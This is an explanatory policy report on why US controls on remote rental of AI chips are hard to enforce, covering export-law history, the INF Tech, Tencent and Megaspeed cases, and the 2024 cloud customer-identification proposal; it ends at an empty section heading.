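# Why controls on remote access to AI chips are hard to enforce

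## How chip rental works and why export law did not cover it

Remote access to an AI chip means using it over a network without possessing it. AI chips are processors that do very many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, for fear that they would speed up Chinese military and surveillance systems. Chinese companies could still rent them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in May 2026, described such rentals as "perfectly legal", even when the data centre was in the United States. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts the largest rentals abroad, and a bill in Congress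 would go further. Both have to apply to a business with several layers, and both build on laws written for shipments.

### Who rents what to whom

The customer rents time on someone else's machines. The chips sit in servers, and fast cables join the servers into a cluster. The customer logs in over the internet, uploads programs and data, runs the programs, and downloads the result, while the chips stay where they are. For an AI developer, the result may be a trained model, which is a file the developer can copy to computers anywhere.

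A large American cloud company can do all the work itself, from buying the chips to billing the customer. Elsewhere, several firms often share the work. Suppose an investment company in Singapore buys 4,000 chips and places them in a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. A Malaysian firm runs the building. A cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power, whether or not it owns the chips) leases the machines from the investor, installs the software that lets customers log in, and sells a two-year block of capacity to a reseller in Dubai. The reseller's customer is an AI developer in Hangzhou. Each of these five parties usually has contracts only with those it deals with directly.

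The investor knows where its chips are and who pays for them, but it may never touch the software. The firm that runs the building provides co-location, which means it leases out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. It can meter the electricity each row of racks uses and log who enters the building, so it can tell that the machines are busy but not whose work they are running. Tan cites a forecast that co-location in Southeast Asia, the region that matters most here, will grow 42 per cent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years.

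The cloud provider knows much more. It has an account name, a means of payment and the network addresses from which people log in. Because it bills for chip use, it also knows exactly how many chips it has assigned and for how long. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run on the chips, in part to protect customers' privacy, but Tan points out that they have the technical ability to do so. Their lack of knowledge is therefore partly a choice, and a rule could in principle change it. In the Johor example, though, the provider's customer is the reseller, a Dubai company. Unless the contract requires the reseller to name the developer in Hangzhou, the provider has a record only of the reseller.

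The companies in the rental chain that own buildings and heavy equipment are the easiest to find, but they tend to know the least about the user. The reseller, which knows the user best, is harder to find because it may own little more than a website and a bank account. After the chips are sold, no company in the chain needs to be American.

### What US export control applies to

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President the power to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", which covers goods, software and technology, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. The President has delegated the power to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which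 writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The EAR sort transactions into those that need a licence and those that do not, and BIS may refuse a licence or grant it on conditions. To find out whether it needs a licence, an exporter works through the questions in BIS's guidance: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Advanced AI chips have their own classification numbers. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The most important group for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may send specified items only with a licence. End uses such as missile or chemical weapons programmes have their own requirements, wherever the buyer is.

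According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters already needed a licence before the November 2026 rule to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China. This requirement applies even when the company takes delivery elsewhere, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group could not avoid the controls by receiving the chips in Singapore.

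The EAR cover more than goods shipped from the United States, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists what the rules cover: everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, foreign goods with enough American content, and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software.

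The last of these categories rests on the foreign direct product rule, which has several versions. Each version has one test for how an item was made and another for where it is going or who is involved. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip made abroad meets the first test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machinery, so nearly every advanced chip meets this test. The second test differs between versions. In one, it depends on whether particular organisations on the Entity List are involved. BIS first created that version for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and in 2022, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, extended the approach to Chinese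 organisations in advanced computing. The version for advanced chips once depended on certain destinations and on the headquarters test. It now applies worldwide, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule keeps that scope.

In the Johor example, US law has applied to the 4,000 chips since they left the factory in Taiwan, and it still applies in Malaysia. An American official could ask whether the investor needed a licence to receive the chips and whether it may resell them. The gap in the law was therefore not a lack of jurisdiction over the hardware.

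### Why renting fell outside

Export law did not cover chip rental because of how it defines an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) first defines one as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The drafters also considered intangible transfers, since releasing technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil counts as a "deemed export". But in a deemed export the foreigner learns something. Someone who rents a chip gets calculations done without acquiring the chip or the knowledge of how to make one.

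BIS first applied this reasoning to the cloud in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts an enquirer describes. In October 2008 an enquirer had asked whether companies that sold computing capacity over the internet were exporting anything. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was a service and fell outside the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the user controlled software or unpublished technical instructions, that would count as an export.

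BIS drew two further conclusions that shaped the business. First, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service was not subject to the EAR. Second, the provider was not the "exporter" of data the customer produced and took away, because the customer was the one who mainly benefited from it. But a customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR reserve that term for persons in the United States. When the customer was abroad, therefore, neither party was the exporter unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent.

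American providers still needed a licence if they knew that their service would directly assist a missile programme in certain countries or a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere. This requirement came from separate provisions of the EAR, which govern what "US persons" may do whether or not a controlled item is involved. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. But the enquirer had told BIS that providers could not see what application a customer was running, and a provider that cannot see this will rarely have such knowledge.

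The same letter shows how an early attempt to control remote use through hardware shipments failed. Under a licence exception called APP, exporters could ship certain computers abroad without a licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, either in person or over a network. The enquirer objected that a cloud service moves work among many machines, so nobody could tell which user was on which machine. BIS agreed, and held that the condition did not apply to cloud services where individual access could not be distinguished. That argument was reasonable for the shared, shifting capacity of 2008, but it fits much less well when a customer reserves a large block of identified chips, as Tan describes Chinese customers in Southeast Asia doing on contracts of five to seven years.

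Later opinions took the same position. In 2011 BIS told cloud providers that they did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could reach customers' controlled data. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS said that no software leaves the country when foreign customers use it on a US server without downloading it, because they send in data and get processed data back. Latham & Watkins credit this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. They also stress that the opinions answered particular questions about providers' duties, and that BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud.

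Then the object of control changed. From 2022 BIS restricted advanced chips because of the computing they could do, and computing is precisely what a cloud provider sells. An exporter now needed a licence to ship a chip to Shanghai, while a data centre in Malaysia needed none to let a company in Shanghai use the same chip all year. Businesses grew up around the difference. Freshfields describe operators that set up in countries with lighter controls, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and sold "GPU as a service" to customers in places the controls were meant to keep chips out of. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the commonest kind of AI chip.)

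It is debatable whether this was an oversight or a policy. The legal position began as neither, since there were no AI chip controls to undermine in 2009. Its survival after 2022 looks more deliberate. Tan suggests that leaving the cloud unrestricted let Washington observe Chinese companies' work, kept revenue with American firms, and saved a further restriction for later bargaining. Tan infers this from the government's inaction, which would have looked much the same if a slow bureaucracy had been struggling to draft a difficult rule. Tan's account does at least explain why officials who knew about the rentals did not hurry.

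The old position may also have protected rentals less completely than the industry believed. On one reading, a chip has a new end user when its computing goes to a new customer, and a change of end user within a country is an in-country transfer. BIS takes roughly this view of large rentals in the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments for Chinese customers "contestable". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably without abandoning it. Computing remains a service, but BIS has attached new duties to the chips.

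### Chips abroad and chips in the United States

This approach works only where there is a shipment to attach duties to. When a chip goes to a data centre outside both the United States and the customer's own country, BIS can make the licence conditional on who will use the chip remotely. Tan writes that BIS had not historically used this power over foreign data centres. BIS had made some use of it, as the APP condition shows, and in January 2026 a BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) required certain buyers of AI chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. But BIS can set these conditions only when an export needs a licence. For years, exporters could send advanced chips without one to several countries with large rental markets, provided that the buyer was not Chinese-owned.

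Export controls do not cover the sale of chips that stay inside the United States. If Nvidia sells chips to a company in Virginia, nothing is exported, and Tan notes that this is true even when the buyer is the subsidiary of a foreign parent. In 2023, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described an extreme case in which a Chinese cloud company could own a data centre in the United States, fill it with chips that no one could lawfully ship to China, and rent them to users in China.

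CSET found that the controls on US persons might apply to such a company. A company located in the United States is a US person, and BIS arguably had the authority to forbid US persons to provide advanced computing to China. But those controls depend on knowledge, so either the sales staff would have to be in the United States or employees at the data centre would have to know who was using the chips, which CSET thought unlikely. The controls are weaker still abroad, because a separately established foreign subsidiary of an American firm is not a US person, and a foreign provider could take its American employees off the China sales team. No other country had an equivalent control, so American firms would have borne most of the cost.

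Much less is known about rentals inside the United States than in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks they probably happen but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If BIS blocks only rentals abroad, renting in the United States becomes more attractive. This is the main argument for the pending Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law.

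### Four facts an enforcer needs

However a customer gets access to the chips, anyone enforcing a limit on rentals must find out who the customer is, how much computing it uses and what for, and whose law applies to the data centre.

The headquarters test depends on a customer's ultimate parent, which can be hard to identify. A network address shows at best where someone logged in, and a virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, can hide even that. A shell company can hide the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Banks address the same problem with know-your-customer checks, which establish who a client is and who owns or controls it. Cloud providers had no such duty under the EAR. As CSET pointed out, they did not even have to record where their customers were or which chips those customers could use, so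 a ban that depended on a provider's knowledge would have been enforceable only if BIS could prove afterwards what the provider had known.

Each provider counts the chips a customer rents so that it can bill for them, but it doesn't count the chips that customer rents elsewhere. A developer can therefore spread its work over several providers' data centres and rent a modest number of chips in each. This is less practical for training one large model, which requires fast links between distant sites and wastes time when the links are slow. It works better for jobs that are easy to divide, such as answering users' queries with a finished model.

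Purpose matters because most rented computing is harmless and governments do not want to stop it. The same chips can train a model for a bank or an army, and the contract will look the same. To tell the two apart, a provider must either inspect the work, which customers pay to keep private, or rely on what the customer declares. Tan mentions restricting only chips more powerful than those needed for routine services such as video streaming and storage. This would reduce the problem by exempting routine customers, but it would not help a provider decide between two customers who both have good reason to want the most powerful chips.

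In the Johor example, the servers are in Malaysia, the owner's papers in Singapore and the reseller's customer file in Dubai, and BIS cannot order a search in any of the three. Tan also cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already short of staff for checking on hardware exports. Most of the vetting would therefore fall to the providers, supervised by host governments that may not want the rule enforced. BIS can refuse the next shipment of chips on its own.

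## Three known cases: INF Tech, Tencent and Megaspeed

### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia without owning any of them. Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation at the time. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, the chips went from Nvidia to Aivres, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and then to an operator in Jakarta, which rented them to INF Tech. They came as 32 GB200 racks of 72 chips each, so the exact count would be 2,304.

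Each step was lawful for a different reason. Nvidia and Aivres are both in California, and a sale inside the United States is not an export. Sending the racks to Jakarta was an export, but exporters did not then need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia unless the headquarters test applied to the buyer. The operator then sold computing power to INF Tech, and BIS had treated such sales as a service since 2009. If INF Tech had ordered the same 32 racks for its own site in Jakarta, the sale would have needed a licence.

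Aivres also had no legal duty to ask who would log in to the racks, and the operator, which knew, had no duty to tell BIS. INF Tech had no reason to hide, and no one in the chain needed false documents or a shell company.

Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. The listing did not stop Nvidia from selling to Aivres. Only in December 2026 did Nvidia say that it had no plans to supply Aivres, whose background it was still finishing checking.

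How much the rental mattered is debatable. Tan points out that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a leading AI model to a new purpose, but orders of magnitude too few to train such a model from scratch. Still, the cluster's computing power is several times the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure that Stan (2026) describes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

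### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging service WeChat, is a much bigger customer. According to Tan's summary, it struck a US$1.2 billion deal in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. The provider is Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure only in 2024, according to Benzinga (2025).

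The round figures seem to combine two contracts. According to a news item republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Datasection agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200 chips for $272 million and place them near Osaka, backed by a three-year, $406 million contract with "one of the world's largest cloud firms". It then signed a second three-year contract, worth $800 million, for a data centre in Sydney, where the first 10,000 chips would be newer B300s costing $521 million. The contracts total about $1.2 billion and the orders 15,000 chips, so only a third of the chips would be B200s in Japan. DIGITIMES also reports a purchase of 625 servers holding 5,000 B200s from the manufacturer Giga Computing, which matches the Osaka figure.

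Tencent's part in the deal is not certain. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, named Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter, and said it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that Barron's relied on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings. Datasection has declined to name its end customer, citing confidentiality.

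Datasection's accounts do name an intermediary, a Tokyo company called NauNau Japan. According to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*, NauNau accounted for 30.5 billion yen of revenue in the financial year to March 2026, essentially all that Datasection earned from AI infrastructure. Datasection evidently knows who the end customer is, since it describes that customer. But an outsider with the accounts and even a full list of Datasection's direct customers would have found one Japanese company renting from another.

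The legal position was even simpler than in Jakarta, because the buyer of the chips was Japanese and exporters could ship to Japan and Australia without a licence. Nvidia told Barron's that "by design" the rules let approved firms build and run clouds outside the controlled countries, and that winning those firms' business served American technology leadership and national security. Nvidia was right about the rules as they then stood. Its second point is a policy judgement that depends on who the clouds' customers are.

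Both contracts would also cover the cost of the hardware within their terms. In Osaka, the customer pays $406 million over three years to use chips that cost $272 million, and the ratio in Sydney is about the same. Datasection has other costs, such as power and the building, but one customer's commitment evidently made the purchase possible. In May 2026, the company ordered another 5,080 B300 chips for a site in Japan.

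### Megaspeed and its largest known customer

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have rented on an even larger scale. Tan writes that both seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, but doesn't say how much either company rented or when. Figures for Alibaba have since come from the internal records of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore.

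Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and passed to an owner called Huang Le Limited, and that November a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). Megaspeed's filings show assets of $33 million and no revenue in 2023, then assets of $3 billion and revenue of $294 million a year later (summarised in AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026). Liang reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025 and had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

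The records, which Reuters reviewed, cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth a total of $13.3 billion. That total overstates the business because it counts deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions as well as purchases. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest deals. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed orders worth about $2.5 billion with Aivres, the server builder that also supplied the racks in Jakarta. The recurring customer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns.

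Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex, one of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and one of $1.52 billion for 440. Both amended an agreement that runs to March 2028. If these systems are racks of 72 chips, as seems likely from their price, 615 of them would hold about 44,000 chips, nineteen times as many as INF Tech's cluster. Other entries cover 625 systems in Indonesia for about $340 million, and more capacity in Malaysia and Thailand.

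Some of the customer's agreements closely match Megaspeed's purchases. One Apex agreement is for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chip from Aivres. Another Apex agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 systems in July 2025. Dividing the capacity by that number gives exactly 180 petaflops per system, roughly what one GB300 rack delivers at a standard level of precision. The matches suggest that Megaspeed bought hardware to fill one customer's orders, but they don't prove that particular machines were for Alibaba.

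The deposits support the same conclusion. They come to about $3.45 million per system, while Speedmatrix's GB300 order cost about $3.8 million per system, including extra components. A customer that pays about nine-tenths of a machine's price before using it takes on much of the risk that an owner usually bears.

This matters because the law before November 2026 treated renting and buying differently, and rules from 2023 aimed to stop shipments of restricted chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. A computing contract that finances particular machines and takes up all their capacity for years resembles both a rental and a purchase. Alibaba treats the arrangement as a computing rental and says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. The records are inconclusive, and Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres and others fulfilled, who ended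 up using the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some of the deals may have required.

### What the authorities are investigating

Coverage of Megaspeed often conflates two suspicions. One, as McQue (2026) describes it in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, is that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to chips outside China. Under the old rules, such sales were generally lawful if the provider had acquired its chips lawfully. The other is diversion, meaning that chips went to China or to some other user for whom the seller needed a licence and had none. That would have been an offence at any time since 2022. The records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China.

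The American investigation concerns diversion. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had spotted suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened a case in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). EconoTimes knew of no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

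The joint statement gives no result for the inspection. An inspector can test for smuggling by comparing serial numbers with invoices and checking whether the machines are where the buyer said they would be. But an inspection reveals little about a rental, because the inspector can't tell who is logged in to a rack by looking at it.

In July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Megaspeed subsidiary Speedmatrix placed an $804 million order for GB300 systems with the server builder Aivres. No one has established that Aivres filled the order, but if it did, Nvidia's newest chips kept reaching Megaspeed indirectly.

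On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four of its affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand, and Alibaba's Apex. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that diversion had occurred. BIS can list a company because of a risk, without proving an offence as a prosecutor must.

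Singapore's police have been conducting their own investigation since at least October 2025, over "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described it as separate from the American one. Wong also said that the chips in question had only passed through Singapore and that his government was asking Washington for more information. Singapore investigates breaches of its own laws but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

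Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. In November it said that it had cooperated with American inspections and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. Nvidia says its policy is to follow the export controls and the government's lists strictly, and that it is cooperating with congressional investigations and has answered Washington's request for documents. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and has promised to challenge it by every legal means.

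In early December Megaspeed was also losing data centre space. DayOne, a data centre operator, told its lenders in late November that it was ending its contracts with Megaspeed's unit Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts of capacity from it in Malaysia. Bloomberg attributed this to unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that DayOne was the latest of several landlords to distance themselves from Megaspeed, and that data centre owners across the region are scrutinising such tenants more closely. Losing a lease takes a provider's machines offline for a time, but it does not determine where they go next.

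### Why ownership is hard to establish

Whether exporters needed a licence to supply Megaspeed's subsidiaries depended first on the headquarters test, and therefore on who Megaspeed's ultimate parent was at the time.

A company register records who holds the shares on a given date. The holder may be another company, which may belong to a third company in a country whose register is closed to the public. A person can also hold shares or a directorship as a nominee, on someone else's behalf. Both arrangements are legal in most places and have ordinary uses. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign founders routinely appoint a local one. A local director's name on a filing therefore isn't evidence that anyone is hiding the company's ownership or that the director controls it.

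An exporter could have learned little from Megaspeed's filings. Swiftdata and Megaspeed list the same two officers, a director and a company secretary. When the Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found that the address belonged to an interior design firm. Alice Huang stopped being a director of Megaspeed in November 2023, but American officials interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left that August. So for about a year and a half, the list of directors did not include the person the US government regarded as running the business.

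A company that buys chips can also change owners. A seller that checked Megaspeed in April 2023 and again that December would have found two different owners. Chips stay in use for years, and shares in the company that owns them can be sold without the chips being moved. An exporter's check covers ownership on the day of the sale, and the exporter may have no right to ask about later changes.

A customer that heavily finances a provider can have more influence than a shareholder over how the chips are used, but a test based on the provider's parent company does not cover that customer. Reuters reported that Apex had made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other providers in the region, more than Megaspeed's total assets at the end of 2024.

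In September 2025 BIS tried to reduce part of the problem with a rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed firms own. Exporters would have had to trace ownership themselves instead of checking names against a list. Tan recounts that China answered with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, and that both governments then suspended their measures. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the rule remains suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then BIS generally has to list each affiliate by name, as it did with the seven companies in November.

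An exporter doesn't always need to find the owner, though, because it can refuse to sell to a buyer that cannot show who its owner is. It has a reason to refuse, since the EAR's definition of knowledge lets BIS infer knowledge from ignored warning signs. A buyer that had no revenue one year and $3 billion of assets the next should have prompted questions, and Commerce began asking them in 2024. But after two years of investigation, two departments with the power to demand records have not publicly established who ultimately controls Megaspeed. A server builder's compliance staff would be trying to answer the same question before a delivery date.

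### Large clusters are hard to hide

Finding a large cluster is easier than identifying who is behind it, because the cluster costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs a great deal of power. *Oracle Batam* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the size of the American company Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. It puts the data centre at 72 megawatts and $2.7 billion, with computing power equal to 84,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Few companies can build or fill a data centre this large, so an agency with a small staff could keep a list of them.

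The deals also left financial records. Megaspeed's agreement with the Malaysian operator YTL, for 96 megawatts over seven years, required a bank guarantee of $300 million, so a bank would have had to vet the company. Datasection publicly announced its contracts, including the number of chips and the price. Megaspeed's growth was visible in the accounts it filed in Singapore. In all three cases, it was much easier to discover that the computing existed than to find out who was using it. Journalists had to identify the users from unnamed sources and internal documents.

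This favours rules that start with the data centre and require its operator to explain who uses it. They would work best for the largest rentals, which also matter most for training new models. They would work less well for a customer the size of INF Tech, whose 32 racks would draw 4 to 5 megawatts at Epoch AI's ratio of power to computing. That is a small share of a large data centre's power, and a satellite image of the roof would not show that a separate customer was there.

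## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

In each of these cases the provider probably knew who was using its chips, but it had no duty to tell the US government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a duty for American cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who trained large AI models on their machines. The proposal would not have covered the rentals in Jakarta, Osaka or Malaysia, because the providers there were foreign companies and were not reselling an American provider's capacity. But it describes each step of identifying a cloud customer, and the public comments show where providers thought those steps would fail.

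### Two orders with different aims

The proposal combined instructions from two presidents. Donald Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign hackers. They rent American servers for theft or espionage and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify foreign customers' identities.

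Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, called for American cloud providers to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the customer identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

Both orders rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. A rule based on this law does not require an export, so it could apply to the rental itself, even if the chips never leave the United States. The proposal covered any "US person" that offered cloud infrastructure, including CSET's hypothetical Chinese-owned American data centre, to which the export controls could hardly apply.

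The proposal was much weaker abroad. The department specified that an American company's foreign subsidiary would not count as an American provider. A subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might have counted as a foreign reseller, but one that owned a data centre in Singapore would have had no duties.

The Commerce Department defined cloud services broadly, as processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition included free trials, as well as content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. The same checks would have applied to someone renting a small server for a website and to a laboratory renting thousands of AI chips.

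### One customer, from sign-up to training run

Suppose two founders in Singapore each own half of an AI start-up that applies for an account with an American cloud provider. The provider must first find out whether the start-up and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, it has nothing more to do. Because this start-up is foreign, the provider must collect its business name, its main address, the country whose law governs it, and the places from which it will use the service. The provider must also record the start-up's means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses used to manage the account, with the time of each access.

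The provider needs the same information about the beneficial owners. The proposal defined these as individuals who own or control at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercise "substantial control" over it, so both founders qualify. The department left out national identity numbers, which it thought too burdensome to verify.

The provider would then have to verify what the founders have told it before opening the account, by inspecting documents, using other methods such as checking a database, or both. It would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Each provider would write its own customer identification programme, suited to its size and risks, and include in it what to do when a check fails. The provider might refuse the account, allow limited use while it keeps trying to verify the customer, or close an account it has already opened. It would keep the records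 for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

A year later an investment fund buys 30 per cent of the start-up. The provider's programme must require customers to report new beneficial owners, and the provider must recheck its information from time to time. Because a beneficial owner is an individual, the provider has to identify a person who controls the fund. If several investors had bought 20 per cent each, none would have counted as a beneficial owner without substantial control, and the department was still asking for comments on what "substantial control" meant.

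Even a complete customer file might not have been enough to apply the export controls' headquarters test, because the proposal required the names of individual owners, not parent companies. A subsidiary of a large listed company may have no individual owner with a 25 per cent stake, and the parent's name was not among the information that every provider would have had to collect.

The start-up then reserves a large block of chips for three months to train a model. The provider must file a report within 15 days if it has "knowledge", in the same broad sense as in the EAR, that the deal could produce a large model useful in cyberattacks. The department planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model later. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 calculations and conditions on the cluster.

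The report would identify the customer and give the expected number of calculations, the start and finish dates and the main type of chip. It would also describe how the start-up protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and list any security breaches that exposed them in the past four years. The department could ask for more, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

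The department gave examples of when companies would have to report. An American company that gave a foreign developer cloud credits as an investment would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them for such a model. A provider that at first thought a training run was too small would have to report the deal once it had reason to think the model would meet the conditions. An American company that trained a model for a foreigner in someone else's building would have to file the report itself.

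None of these steps would have stopped the start-up from training its model, even if the new investor was Chinese. The proposal would have required checks and reports but no licence. The department could have barred or restricted customers only through "special measures" against people or countries that it had linked to malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had at least 180 days to apply such a measure, long enough for a three-month training run to finish.

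### Resellers, certificates and exemptions

If the start-up had instead rented American capacity through a reseller in Dubai, the reseller would have had to do the identity checks. The American provider would have had to ensure that the reseller had a written programme that met the same standard, and to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not corrected a failure, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

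This would have let the US enforce its rule in a country where its officials have no powers, because the reseller would lose its supply if it refused to comply. But the customer's file would have stayed in Dubai. The American provider would have received a description of the reseller's procedures and statistics such as how many customers the reseller had failed to verify. It would have learned the start-up's name only if the reseller reported a large training run.

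The proposal would have required providers to certify to the department every year that their programmes and those of their foreign resellers were up to date. They would have listed their foreign resellers, reported how many foreign accounts they had not verified, and said when they would cut those customers off. The department could have assessed a provider's compliance or requested an audit. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. A wilful violation could have brought a $1 million fine and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

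A provider could have avoided the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and stop abuse of its service. The department would have considered whether the provider shared information about threats with other companies and helped law enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) considered this route more promising than identity checks. It said that providers would need a list of minimum requirements, time to set up their programmes, and a fair procedure before the department could withdraw an exemption. Exempt providers would still have had to report on AI training, which suggests that the department did not expect software for detecting hackers to reveal who was building large models.

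### What the checks would cost

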